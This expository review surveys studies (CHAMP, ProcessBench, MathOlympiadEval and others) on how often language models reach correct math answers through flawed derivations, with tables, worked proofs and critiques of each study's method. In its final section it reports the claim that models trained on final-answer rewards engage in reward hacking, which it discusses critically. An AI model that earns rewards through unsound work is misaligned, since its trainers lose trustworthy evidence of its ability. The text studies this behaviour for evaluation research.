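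With best-of-256 sampling, the small Qwen model reached the correct answer on 25 of the 90 problems (27.8%), and four of those 25 solutions (16.0%) were flawed. A reward model from the Qwen2.5-Math project scored all the solutions in this comparison, which may have favored the small Qwen model if the reward model is better at identifying sound solutions in the Qwen models' style than in Llama's.

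A comparison with Oat-Zero, another 1.5B Qwen model, trained with final-answer reinforcement learning, also rests on small numbers. Oat-Zero answered 27 of the AIME problems correctly, two more than the standard model, but seven of those solutions (25.9%) were flawed. That left 20 sound solutions, against the standard model's 21. Wang and colleagues suspect that the lack of supervision over intermediate steps raised the flawed share. However, a difference of three flawed solutions could easily be chance, and the two models differ in more than the reward.

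For the 72B Qwen model, the share of answer-correct solutions with flawed derivations rose from MATH to AIME to Omni-MATH. The flawed solutions were also longer, averaging about 876 units of length on the MATH problems, compared with 537 for all answer-correct solutions. Length is probably not the cause, since harder problems tend to require longer solutions and produce more errors. The sample is also tiny. The exact average of 875.75 implies that the number of flawed MATH solutions was a multiple of four, possibly just four.

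### Could a model do the reading?

Relying on human readers limited the size of the study, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the flawed solutions. They had several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, classify 453 solutions that people had also judged as correct or incorrect. They measured how many of the flawed solutions each model caught and how many of the solutions it marked incorrect were actually flawed. None of the models performed satisfactorily. They all predate 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

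The researchers also examined the internal activations of the models that wrote the solutions for signs of the flaws. They projected the activations for each solution onto a two-dimensional map, where correct and incorrect solutions tended to form separate regions. Flawed solutions with correct answers were scattered across both regions but tended slightly to lie nearer the incorrect solutions. This suggests that they are hard to detect from the activations, but the projection discards most of the information, and a detector trained on the full activations might do better.

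### Models that reason at length

In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Wang and colleagues listed as a limitation that they had tested no long-reasoning models. These models write out an extended train of thought, often with checks and corrections, before they present a shorter answer. In the final version, published that November, they added a small test of one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and said only that they had not run extensive experiments.

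The model answered 69 of the AIME problems correctly, using a weighted vote over 64 solutions. The annotators read only the final presentation, not the preceding thoughts, and found errors in two of the 69, or about 3%. In both cases the thoughts were correct, so the model had introduced the error while writing them up.

This 3% is not comparable with the 16.0% for the small Qwen model. Many of the final presentations left out so much that Wang and colleagues had difficulty verifying the reasoning. Under their original rules, leaving out essential steps counts as a jump in reasoning and makes a solution flawed. If they had applied that rule to the terse presentations, the flawed share could have been far higher, even if the model's thoughts included all the missing steps and those steps were correct.

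## Full solutions against final answers on high-school contest problems (CHAMP, 2024)

Annotators can find a large share of solutions flawed without penalizing terseness. In *CHAMP*, Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024) counted only objective mistakes, but still rejected most of the solutions with correct final answers from each of the four models they tested. The models, all from 2023, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and Google's PaLM 2 Medium.

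CHAMP has 270 problems from *Problem-Solving Strategies*, Arthur Engel's training book for high-school competitions. There are 80 on number theory, 40 on combinatorics, and 50 each on polynomials, sequences and inequalities. All of them need a trick or a creative strategy. Mao and colleagues wrote a full solution to every problem and added "concepts", general facts such as a factoring formula, and "hints", tricks specific to that problem.

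CHAMP assigned each problem at random to one of the four models, keeping the mix of topics even, and collected two solutions from that model. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other also listed its concepts and hints. The researchers read all 540 solutions and marked the first wrong step in each or declared the solution fully correct. They counted arithmetic errors and misread questions as mistakes, but not strategies that merely looked unpromising.

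Mao and colleagues did the marking themselves because it required a high level of mathematical expertise. The models of the time could not replace them. When the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo their own 270 reference solutions, presented as a student's work, it reported a mistake in 161 of them.

### From two accuracies to a flawed share

The table shows results for the prompt that contains only the problem. Mao and colleagues report the two accuracies. The counts are the whole numbers that fit those percentages, and the count of 32 sound solutions matches the total in their paper.

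| Model | Problems | Correct answers | Sound solutions | Final-answer accuracy | Full-solution accuracy | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67 | 23 | 4 | 34.3% | 6.0% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 68 | 37 | 12 | 54.4% | 17.6% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 38 | 15 | 56.7% | 22.4% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 Medium | 68 | 13 | 1 | 19.1% | 1.5% | 92% |

If we assume that every fully correct solution also has a correct final answer, 19 of GPT-3.5's 23 correct answers (about 83%) had flawed derivations, because only 4 of its solutions were fully correct. The same calculation gives about 68% for GPT-4 (25 of 37), 61% for GPT-4 Turbo (23 of 38) and 92% for PaLM 2 Medium (12 of 13).

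The assumption is reasonable, but grading errors could make it false. The model summarized its answer in one sentence, and GPT-4 compared the summary with the reference answer. Mao and colleagues checked 500 examples by hand and found both the summaries and the grades at least 97% accurate, so a sound solution could occasionally have had its correct answer marked wrong. One such error would hardly change the GPT figures, but it could change PaLM 2 Medium's substantially, because that model had only one sound solution.

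With about 68 problems per model, the individual shares are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 76% for GPT-4 Turbo and from about 64% to nearly 100% for PaLM 2 Medium. The models also worked on different problems, and GPT-4's set seems to have been easy, since it answered 54.4% of its 68 problems correctly but only 41.9% of all 270. The ranking of the three GPT models is therefore uncertain. Across all models, 79 of the 111 correct answers (71%) came with a flawed derivation, and this overall share is much clearer than the individual ones. Lewkowycz and colleagues had put Minerva's share at 30% on the hardest level of MATH.

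PaLM 2 Medium's correct final answers rest on flawed derivations most often, but its gap between final-answer and full-solution accuracy is the smallest, under 18 percentage points, because it got so few final answers right.

### Guessing the commonest answer

These shares are so high partly because many CHAMP answers are easy to guess. Mao and colleagues calculated how well a solver with no mathematical ability could do by always giving the most common answer of the right type. It would answer "no" to the 42 yes-or-no questions, 0 to the 162 questions that ask for a number, and "none" to the 21 that ask for a list of solutions. For the 45 that ask for an expression, it would add up the problem's variables, for example n + k.

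This solver would score 33.0%, more than GPT-3.5 (28.5%) or PaLM 2 Medium (14.1%) scored on the full set without hints. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because whoever chose the guesses had seen the answer key, while a model given one problem has no way to tell that 0 is the most common numerical answer in the set. But the models' training data probably included many contest problems, from which they could have learned that equations in such problems often have no solutions.

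If a model can derive the answers to 20% of the problems and guesses the rest with a 33% success rate, guessing adds about 26 percentage points to its final-answer accuracy. Its accuracy is then 46%, and its flawed share, the fraction of correct answers that lack a sound derivation, is 57%. If guesses succeed only 1% of the time, a model with the same mathematical ability has an accuracy of about 21% and a flawed share of about 4%. In CHAMP, about a third of the unsound attempts ended in the correct answer, as in the first example.

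Answers on MATH are harder to guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) sorts the answers to 7,399 MATH training problems by their form. Small integers make up 24.41%, and the chance of guessing one correctly without reasoning is 4.76%, or one in 21. That figure seems to assume a blind guess over a short range of integers, so a guesser who knew the most common answers would do better. Still, 4.76% is far below CHAMP's 33.0%.

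A model can also find an answer by trying a few cases. In one CHAMP problem, the solver must work out how close a power of 36 can come to a power of 5, that is, how small |36^m − 5^n| can get when both exponents are whole numbers greater than 0. GPT-4 tried five pairs and answered 11, which came from m = 1 and n = 2 and was smaller than the other four values. The answer is correct, but Mao and colleagues rejected the solution because checking five pairs doesn't prove that no other pair gives a smaller value.

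The missing proof is short. Every power of 36 ends in 6 and every power of 5 ends in 5, so the difference ends in 1 if 36^m is larger and in 9 if 5^n is larger. A difference below 11 would therefore have to be 36^m − 5^n = 1 or 5^n − 36^m = 9. In the first case, 5^n would equal 36^m − 1, which is always divisible by 7. In the second, 5^n would be divisible by 3. Both are impossible because the only prime factor of 5^n is 5.

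### Rewriting proofs as questions

CHAMP's answers are guessable partly because many of its problems were originally proof problems. Most of the number theory problems and many of the inequalities in Engel's book require a proof, so Mao and colleagues rewrote them as questions with checkable answers. For example, one problem in the book is to prove that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is never prime for an integer n greater than 1. The CHAMP version is to find how many integers n from 1 to 99 make n⁴ + 4ⁿ prime, and the answer is 1.

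The original proof has two cases. If n is even, both terms are even, so the sum is an even number greater than 2 and cannot be prime. If n is odd and greater than 1, it can be written as 2k + 1 with k at least 1. Setting b = 2^k turns the sum into n⁴ + 4b⁴, which factors as

(n² + 2nb + 2b²) × (n² − 2nb + 2b²)

The second factor equals (n − b)² + b². Since b is at least 2, this factor is at least 4, and the first is larger. The sum is therefore a product of two numbers greater than 1. The only remaining case is n = 1, which gives 5, a prime.

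A model can answer the rewritten question without the factorization, which was the difficult part of the problem. It can calculate 5, 32, 145, 512 and 1649 for the first five values of n, notice that only the first is prime, guess that the pattern continues, and still get full credit for the answer. Because the range is finite, someone with a computer could also test all 99 values, which would be a valid solution but would prove less than the original problem required.

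Other rewritten problems have the same weakness. A task to prove that 323 divides 20ⁿ + 16ⁿ − 3ⁿ − 1 for every even n became a question about the possible remainders, and trying n = 2 gives 646, which is twice 323 and so leaves a remainder of 0. A task to prove that an equation has no positive integer solutions became a request to find them all, and a failed search suggests the right answer, that there are none. One inequality became a question about how many integers from 101 to 1000 satisfy it, and all 900 do.

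Flawed derivations are especially likely to reach the correct answer on questions about the smallest or largest value, because the extreme often occurs when all the variables are equal. GPT-3.5 was asked to find the smallest value of x²/y² + y²/z² + z²/x² − (y/x + z/y + x/z) for positive x, y and z. The correct answer is 0, which occurs when x = y = z. The model got 0 by showing that each of the two sums is at least 3 and subtracting 3 from 3, which is invalid because the second sum can be larger than 3.

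That subtraction is invalid. The second sum can be much larger than 3, and the solution doesn't show that it never exceeds the first. If the two sums were swapped, the same argument would again give a minimum of 0, but 0 would then be the maximum and there would be no minimum. A valid proof sets a = x/y, b = y/z and c = z/x. The expression becomes a² + b² + c² − (ab + bc + ca), which is half the sum of the squares of a − b, b − c and c − a, so it is never negative.

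Some CHAMP problems are hard to answer correctly by guessing. In one, the solver must count the ways to cover a 2 × 11 rectangle with 2 × 1 tiles, and is unlikely to guess the answer, 144. GPT-4 Turbo derived it correctly by noting that every tiling ends in either one vertical tile or two horizontal ones, so the count for each length is the sum of the counts for the previous two lengths.

### Guessable answers in later benchmarks

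Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) converted proofs in a similar way in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. Each problem in their benchmark, IneqMath, asks for either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, such as "≥". Always giving the most common answer scores 18.0%. OpenAI's o3 gave the correct answer to 37.0% of the 200 test problems and a fully acceptable solution to 21.0%, which implies that about 43% of its correct answers came with flawed solutions. xAI's Grok 3 mini scored 71.5% and 6.0%, which implies about 92%.

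These shares are not directly comparable with CHAMP's because language models judged the steps and rejected solutions for logical gaps and unjustified approximations as well as plain errors. Sheng and colleagues had checked these judges against human labels. But the most familiar shortcut, drawing a general conclusion from a few specific cases, was still common. It appeared in an average of 59.7% of solutions across the tested models, including solutions with wrong answers.

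Some evidence suggests that the form of the answer matters separately from difficulty. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that replace the essential derivation with guessing, numerical search or a similar shortcut. They found these in 42% of solutions to the math questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, but in only 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark that is also among the hardest. They suggest this may be because integers are easier to search for than formulas, but do not claim to have shown the cause. Models took fewer shortcuts in physics generally, so the subject may explain some of the difference.

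How often correct answers rest on flawed derivations also depends on the problem. In *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025), models mostly gave both a correct answer and a correct justification, or neither. But on one problem, Gemini 2.0 Pro, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 all found the correct answer and none justified it. A benchmark with many such problems would show a high share of correct answers with flawed derivations, even for models that reason soundly elsewhere. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) lists CHAMP, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH among the benchmarks where a solver can sometimes guess the answer without a sound argument.

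Benchmark designers can exclude the easiest guesses. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) requires every question to have an "unguessable" answer, meaning one that a reader would have no realistic chance of getting in several guesses without working out the details. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls such measures only a partial defense, because nobody checks whether the model reached the answer for the right reasons. An intricate answer would stop a solver who always says 0, but it would be less effective against a model that works out the first few cases and extrapolates the correct formula.

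### What hints did to the derivations

The second prompt, which included concepts and hints, improved GPT-4 Turbo's derivations more than its final answers. Final-answer accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.7%, while full-solution accuracy doubled from 22.4% to 44.8%. The share of correct answers with flawed derivations fell from 61% to about 35%.

| Model | Correct answers, without and with hints | Sound solutions | Flawed share |
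|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23 → 22 | 4 → 11 | 83% → 50% |
| GPT-4 | 37 → 36 | 12 → 23 | 68% → 36% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38 → 46 | 15 → 30 | 61% → 35% |
| PaLM 2 Medium | 13 → 10 | 1 → 0 | 92% → 100% |

With hints, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got one fewer correct answer, but their numbers of sound solutions at least roughly doubled. The hints would have seemed useless to both models if only the final answers in these samples had been checked. The flat totals are partly due to chance, since hints raised GPT-4's final-answer accuracy from 41.9% to 53.0% on the full set of 270 problems. PaLM 2 Medium could not use the extra information.

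One of the yes-or-no problems shows how a hint can improve a derivation without changing the answer. The question is whether (x² − 1)(y² − 1) + 1985 = z² has integer solutions. The correct answer is "no", which a model could easily guess. The hints are to consider the equation modulo 9, that is, to compare remainders after division by 9, and that 1985 leaves remainder 5. The accompanying concept is that squares leave remainder 0, 1, 4 or 7. So (x² − 1)(y² − 1) can leave only 0, 1, 3 or 6, while z² − 1985 can leave only 2, 4, 5 or 8. The two sides can never be equal, so a model that follows the hints has a proof that there are no solutions.

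Irrelevant information can lower accuracy. When Mao and colleagues substituted unrelated concepts from the same topic, without hints, GPT-4 Turbo's final-answer accuracy on the full set fell from 58.1% to 51.9%. Sheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in full-solution accuracy. Adding one or two of the most frequently used theorems to the prompt, whether or not they suited the problem, helped Gemini 2.5 Pro but hurt o3-mini, o4-mini and Grok 3 mini. Theorems chosen to fit the problem improved o3-mini's results by up to 11%.

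## Four benchmarks of rising difficulty under one protocol (ProcessBench, 2024)

The shares of correct answers with flawed derivations on GSM8K, MATH and CHAMP come from different annotators, who applied different rules to solutions by different models, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation comes from the problems. ProcessBench allows a cleaner comparison because its annotators followed one set of rules for problems from four benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues, from the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models, released it in December 2024 and presented it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025.

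ProcessBench is designed to test whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution it is given, so its figures on how often correct answers rest on flawed derivations are a by-product. It contains 3,400 solutions, 400 for GSM8K problems and 1,000 each for problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half of the solutions in each group have the correct final answer.

### Preparing and reading the solutions

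Twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters generated the solutions. Four are from Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 series, and eight are from the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 series, including two that specialize in math.

ProcessBench treats each paragraph of a solution as a step, but some models put every formula in its own paragraph, while others pack several arguments into one. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed all line breaks and told Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert new ones without changing the words. In one example, a solution about the foci of an ellipse went from about ten fragments, some containing only a formula, to four steps that each make a complete point. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the researchers removed any whose final answer had changed.

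The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam before they started, but they still found the competition problems difficult. When they were unsure how to solve a problem, they hesitated to judge individual steps, which made their work slower and less reliable. Zheng and colleagues then gave them the reference solutions but told them to keep checking every step of the model's solution. A solution entered the benchmark only if three annotators agreed on it, which excluded about 30% of solutions. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for logic and science, follows a very similar procedure.

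The instructions list four kinds of error:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, which are misunderstandings of a concept or of the problem
- completeness errors, which are missing conditions, constraints or justifications that affect the solution's validity

A solution that leaves out a necessary argument can count as flawed even if everything in it is true. The list of error types was only a guide, and annotators could also use their own judgment. They did not record which type of error they found, because Zheng and colleagues considered the types too hard to separate. The labels therefore don't show how many flawed solutions contain a false statement and how many only leave out a necessary argument.

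### A labeled solution

The paper prints one complete record from the dataset, a solution by Qwen2-7B-Instruct to a MATH problem. The task is to find the integer n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution has five steps, which ProcessBench numbers from 0:

- Step 0 notes correctly that cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1 subtracts 360° from 568° and gets cos 568° = cos 208°, which is also correct.
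- Step 2 observes that cosine is symmetric about 180°, and concludes that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). It then replaces cos 208° with cos(−28°).
- Step 3 replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, because cosine has the same value for an angle and its negative.
- Step 4 answers 28.

The annotators marked step 2. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but this means that cos θ = cos(360° − θ). The formula in the solution is missing a minus sign, since cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The correct formula turns cos 208° into cos 152°, so the answer should have been 152. The reasoning in step 3 is valid, but it starts from the wrong angle.

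This solution's final answer is wrong, but the same reasoning would give a correct answer if one number in the problem were changed. If the problem had asked about cos 630°, step 1 would have given 270°, the false formula would have turned that into −90°, and the solution would have answered 90. The correct formula also gives 360 − 270 = 90. The two agree because cos 270° is 0, so the missing minus sign makes no difference. The final answer would match the key, but step 2 would still be the first wrong step.

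For this type of problem, such luck is rare. Of the 179 whole-degree angles from 181° to 359° that step 1 could produce, only 270° makes the false formula give the correct answer. A high share of flawed derivations among correct answers therefore requires problems where an error is more likely to leave the answer correct, or solutions whose errors don't affect the calculation. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) gives some evidence of such solutions. It checked 90 solutions by Llama 3.1 70B that had correct answers but in which a reasoning model had flagged an error. The solutions later ignored or corrected some of the errors that were real.

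### The shares on the four benchmarks

The flawed share rises from one benchmark to the next, and none of the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

| Benchmark | Flawed solutions among those with correct answers | Flawed share | 95% interval | Average steps in a sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 1.4–7.1% | 5.1 |
| MATH | 94 of 500 | 18.8% | 15.5–22.5% | 6.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 | 32.2% | 28.1–36.5% | 8.7 |
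| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 | 51.8% | 47.3–56.3% | 7.4 |

Solution length explains little of the rise in the flawed share, although solutions to harder problems tend to be longer and so give a model more chances to make a mistake. If every step had the same independent chance of being wrong, GSM8K's flawed share of 3.5% over about five steps would imply a 0.7% chance per step. At that rate, about 5% of eight-step solutions would be flawed, far below the shares on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Sound solutions were also shorter on Omni-MATH than on OlympiadBench, although Omni-MATH's flawed share was much higher.

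Errors in checking the final answers probably explain little of it either. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared the final answers with the reference answers. If it accepted a wrong one, annotators would almost certainly have found an error in that solution, which would inflate the flawed share. This is most likely on Omni-MATH, where the answers are the most varied. But even if 10 of the 500 accepted answers there were wrong, removing them would lower the share only from 51.8% to 50.8%.

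Missing justifications could matter more. A grade-school word problem requires little justification beyond the arithmetic, but many olympiad problems, like those in CHAMP, need a proof that a model can leave out and still answer correctly. Some of the rise may therefore occur because full solutions to harder problems require more justification, not because models write false statements more often. ProcessBench doesn't label the kinds of error, so its data can't separate these two causes.

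### Shares for individual models

Zheng and colleagues charted each model's flawed share on the three harder benchmarks. They report that the share is consistently higher on harder problems for every model, and that no model has a notably higher share than the others. The chart leaves out GSM8K, which had only seven flawed solutions across the twelve models.

The chart shows bars without printed values. An appendix table gives each model's numbers of flawed and sound solutions, but the flawed ones include solutions with wrong final answers, so the table does not show what share of correct answers rest on flawed derivations. That share can be calculated from the released dataset, where each record lists the model, whether the final answer was correct, and where the first wrong step is.

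Only six of the twelve models appear on all three benchmarks in Zheng and colleagues' chart: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B and 72B, Qwen2.5 7B, and the two math models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are missing from MATH because of a bug in the researchers' code. The researchers dropped models with low accuracy on the two harder benchmarks, so the other four appear only on MATH and the chart cannot show a rise for them.

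The six models are enough to rule out that the overall share rose only because different models wrote the solutions to the harder problems. Dropping the weakest models was also more likely to lower the shares on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH than to raise them.

The evidence that no model stands out is weaker. On Omni-MATH, the 500 correct answers come from eight models, or about 62 per model. If 32 of a model's 62 solutions are flawed, the flawed share is 52%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 64%. A difference of 10 percentage points between two models could easily be chance, and a real difference of that size could easily go unnoticed. The result is therefore compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding of higher flawed shares for Llama models than for Qwen's math models on AIME problems.

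### Why the shares are not rates for the full benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues selected solutions to make a good test of error detection. They took equal numbers with correct and incorrect final answers and avoided drawing too many from the weakest or strongest models. The Omni-MATH figure in the table therefore does not mean that half of all correct answers on that benchmark rest on flawed derivations.

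The equal split mainly affects the total number of flawed solutions. Annotators found errors in 759 of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions, but 500 of those had wrong answers by design, so the total is a poor measure of how often models make mistakes. The split does not in itself distort the flawed share, which counts only solutions with correct answers.

Balancing the models can distort the overall flawed share. Suppose a strong model answers 60 of 100 problems correctly with a flawed share of 30%, and a weak model answers 20 correctly with a flawed share of 60%. Of their 80 correct answers, 18 + 12 = 30 are flawed, or 37.5%. A sample with equal numbers from each model would have an expected flawed share of 45%. If the models' shares are as similar as the chart suggests, the actual distortion is smaller than in this example.

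ProcessBench also excludes solutions on which annotators could not agree. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these may involve particularly hard problems, so leaving them out could make the sample easier than the benchmarks themselves. The exclusion could have raised or lowered the flawed shares, depending on how many of the discarded solutions with correct answers were flawed, which is unknown.

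*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a follow-up by the same team, comes closer to a natural rate, though for only one model. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight solutions to each problem, then had people annotate a random sample of those with correct answers. The share with flawed derivations was 5.1% on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH.

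The benchmarks rank in the same order as in ProcessBench, but the flawed shares on the three harder ones are 5 to 8 points lower. The way solutions were selected could explain this, and so could the use of a model trained specifically for math. Random selection also favors easier problems, because a problem that the model answers correctly in all eight attempts contributes eight solutions to the pool, while one that it answers correctly once contributes one. If each solved problem counted equally, the flawed shares would probably be higher.

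### Was ProcessBench the first to show the rise?

Zheng and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to present evidence that current models make more errors on harder problems even when they reach the correct answer. Minerva's 2022 results by difficulty level had already provided such evidence, but the ProcessBench paper does not cite them.

The claim is therefore too strong, unless "current" is meant to exclude a model from 2022. But the earlier evidence was apparently only 11 flawed solutions, all from one model on one benchmark. ProcessBench has 1,700 solutions with correct answers, of which 521 are flawed, and the rise appears both across benchmarks and within individual models. The pattern was already plausible, and these results support it well, at least for open models from 2024.

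### Reward models and the 521 flawed solutions

The 521 solutions are also a useful test for process reward models. A popular way to train these models replaces human labels with a program that has a language model continue a partial solution several times, then labels the latest step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. A false step that often leads to the correct answer therefore gets a good label.

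*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compares two reward models that started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model. One was trained on PRM800K, in which people labeled the steps, and the other on Math-Shepherd, which was labeled automatically. The table shows how often each model found the first wrong step. The paper reports results for all flawed solutions and for those with correct answers, and subtracting the second group from the first gives the figures for wrong answers.

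| Benchmark | Human labels: wrong answers | Human labels: correct answers | Automatic labels: wrong answers | Automatic labels: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48% | 50% | 21% | 10% |
| OlympiadBench | 37% | 32% | 8% | 4% |
| Omni-MATH | 31% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

The reward model trained on human labels did about equally well whether or not the final answer was correct. The one trained on automatic labels did worse everywhere, and its success rate fell by half or more when the answer was correct, as one would expect if it had learned from its training labels to accept steps that lead to correct answers.

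The automatic method works much better on grade-school problems. The team also trained a reward model on a larger automatically labeled set of its own and scored it with F1, which is high only if a model both finds the errors and accepts the sound solutions. This model scored 77.0 on GSM8K, against 68.2 for the model trained on human labels, but only 20.2 against 44.3 on Omni-MATH. The GSM8K score fits DeepMind's earlier result on that benchmark, where a reward model trained only on final answers had learned to judge steps fairly well. The final answer is a good guide to the steps when 3.5% of correct answers rest on flawed derivations, but not when half of them do.

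On Omni-MATH, the same automatically trained model also rejected 58% of the sound solutions. This is probably because the continuations on hard problems often fail even after a correct step, so the program labels that step as wrong.

Reward models improved considerably when the team trained them only on examples where the automatic labels and a language model agreed on the location of the error. The best of these models, with 72 billion parameters, found the first wrong step in 64.5% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also used ProcessBench and again reported a very low F1 score for a reward model trained on automatically generated "pseudo labels". The paper concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this task.

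Zheng and colleagues see the same weakness in reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. If a model's solutions resembled those in ProcessBench, about one in 29 rewards on GSM8K would go to a flawed derivation, compared with more than half on Omni-MATH.

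## Models trained on final-answer rewards (MathOlympiadEval and the miracle-steps study, 2025)

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open reasoning models from early 2025, learned to solve math problems largely through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check whether these models' correct answers came with valid derivations. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, has 204 competition problems, of which 58 ask for a proof and 146 for a final answer. Of the final-answer problems, 59 come from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, 31 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and 56 from OpenMathReasoning, an NVIDIA dataset that draws on the math forum Art of Problem Solving.

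The dataset has one solution per problem, written by one of the two models. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the solutions and had access to the official ones. They accepted a solution only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, which is stricter than most of the rules described so far. Three different annotators reviewed each label, one after another.

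| Source | Problems | Correct answers | Sound solutions | Flawed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad preliminaries | 59 | 52 | 28 | 46.2% | 33–59% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 | 42.3% | 30–56% |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 | 100% | 77–100% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 50.4% | 41–59% |

Final-answer accuracy was 80.1%, but full-solution accuracy was 39.7%, so about half of the correct answers rested on flawed derivations. The IMO result is striking, though it rests on only 13 correct answers. The paper does not give separate results for the two models.

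Guo and colleagues describe the flawed solutions as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without acquiring the skill its trainers wanted. The study can't establish this because it doesn't compare these models with similar ones trained without final-answer rewards. ProcessBench found that 51.8% of correct answers from 2024 open models on Omni-MATH rested on flawed solutions, so a share of about half on hard problems was not new.

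The annotators probably judged only a short write-up, since the dataset stores each model's detailed reasoning separately from its solution, and the solutions average only about five steps. The model may have worked out some of the missing arguments beforehand. Wang and colleagues also judged short write-ups when they found the 3% for a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, but they were lenient about omitted steps.

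### The conflicting 57.7% figure

The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions with flawed reasoning, but the results table gives the same figure as the share of correct answers with sound reasoning. They can't both be right, and both are still in the latest version, which Guo and colleagues posted on 24 June 2025.

The other numbers in the table show that 57.7% is the share of correct answers with sound solutions. The table lists 52 correct answers to 56 OpenMathReasoning problems and a full-solution accuracy of 53.6%, which means 30 solutions were sound. Those 30 are 57.7% of the 52 correct answers, so the other 42.3% had flawed solutions.

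In the introduction, the figure also serves as a warning that flawed solutions may be contaminating the data developers use to train new models. But according to the methods section, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B generated the solutions for this study. If so, even the corrected figure describes new solutions to the dataset's problems, which are not necessarily the ones developers train on.

### Guesses, fallacies and a superfluous check

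Annotators gave each flawed solution a main error type. Logical fallacies account for 59.8% and guesses for 34.1%. The remaining 6% or so are circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and calculation errors. These percentages cover all flawed solutions, including proofs and solutions with wrong answers. "Logical fallacy" also includes any faulty reasoning that fits no other category, so its high share is not very informative.

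One of the guesses is the model's solution to a Chinese problem, where it has to find f(2016) ÷ 2016 for a function f with f(0) = 1008. For every real x, f(x + 4) − f(x) is at most 2(x + 1), and f(x + 12) − f(x) is at least 6(x + 5). The model assumes that f is quadratic, although this is not given in the problem. It then finds the only coefficients that satisfy both inequalities and correctly answers 504.

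The valid argument is no longer than the guess. Applying the first inequality at x, x + 4 and x + 8 shows that f(x + 12) − f(x) is at most 2(x + 1) + 2(x + 5) + 2(x + 9), which equals 6(x + 5). By the second inequality, the same difference is at least 6(x + 5), so every inequality must be an equality. Therefore f(x + 4) − f(x) = 2(x + 1), and adding the 504 increments from x = 0 to x = 2012 to f(0) gives f(2016) = 1008². Dividing by 2016 gives 504.

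An IMO solution has a much larger gap. The problem asks for all composite numbers n whose divisors, listed in increasing order, each divide the sum of the next two. The answer is the powers of primes. The model shows correctly that these work and that a product of two different primes doesn't. For all other numbers, it writes only that "similar contradictions arise".

That sentence replaces the hardest part of the proof. Let p and q be the two smallest primes that divide n, with p < q. The divisors of n below q are then 1, p, ..., pʲ for some j ≥ 1. Since divisors come in pairs whose product is n, n/q, n/pʲ and n/pʲ⁻¹ are consecutive divisors. The property requires n/q to divide the sum of the other two, which is (1 + p) × n/pʲ. So pʲ must divide q(1 + p), which is impossible because p divides neither q nor 1 + p.

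In another IMO solution, the model wrongly deduces that a ≥ d from a + b ≥ c + d and c ≤ b. Both premises hold when a = 1, b = 5, c = 2 and d = 3, but the conclusion fails. The deduction would need c ≥ b instead. The conclusion happens to be true of the function in the problem, so the model still finds the right family of functions.

At least one of the printed examples is a questionable rejection. In the problem, an intelligence station uses one of four passwords each week, chosen at random from the three it did not use the week before. It uses password A in week 1, and the model must find the probability that it uses A in week 7. The model correctly calculates each week's probability as (1 − Pₙ) ÷ 3, where Pₙ is the probability for the week before, and reaches the correct answer, 61/243.

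The model then checks this with a general formula and makes two sign errors that cancel out. It had already derived the answer correctly before the check, though Guo and colleagues describe the result as a doubly flawed process that "paradoxically arrives at the correct answer". A reader who ignored errors that didn't affect the answer, as Wang and colleagues' annotators could, would probably have accepted this solution.

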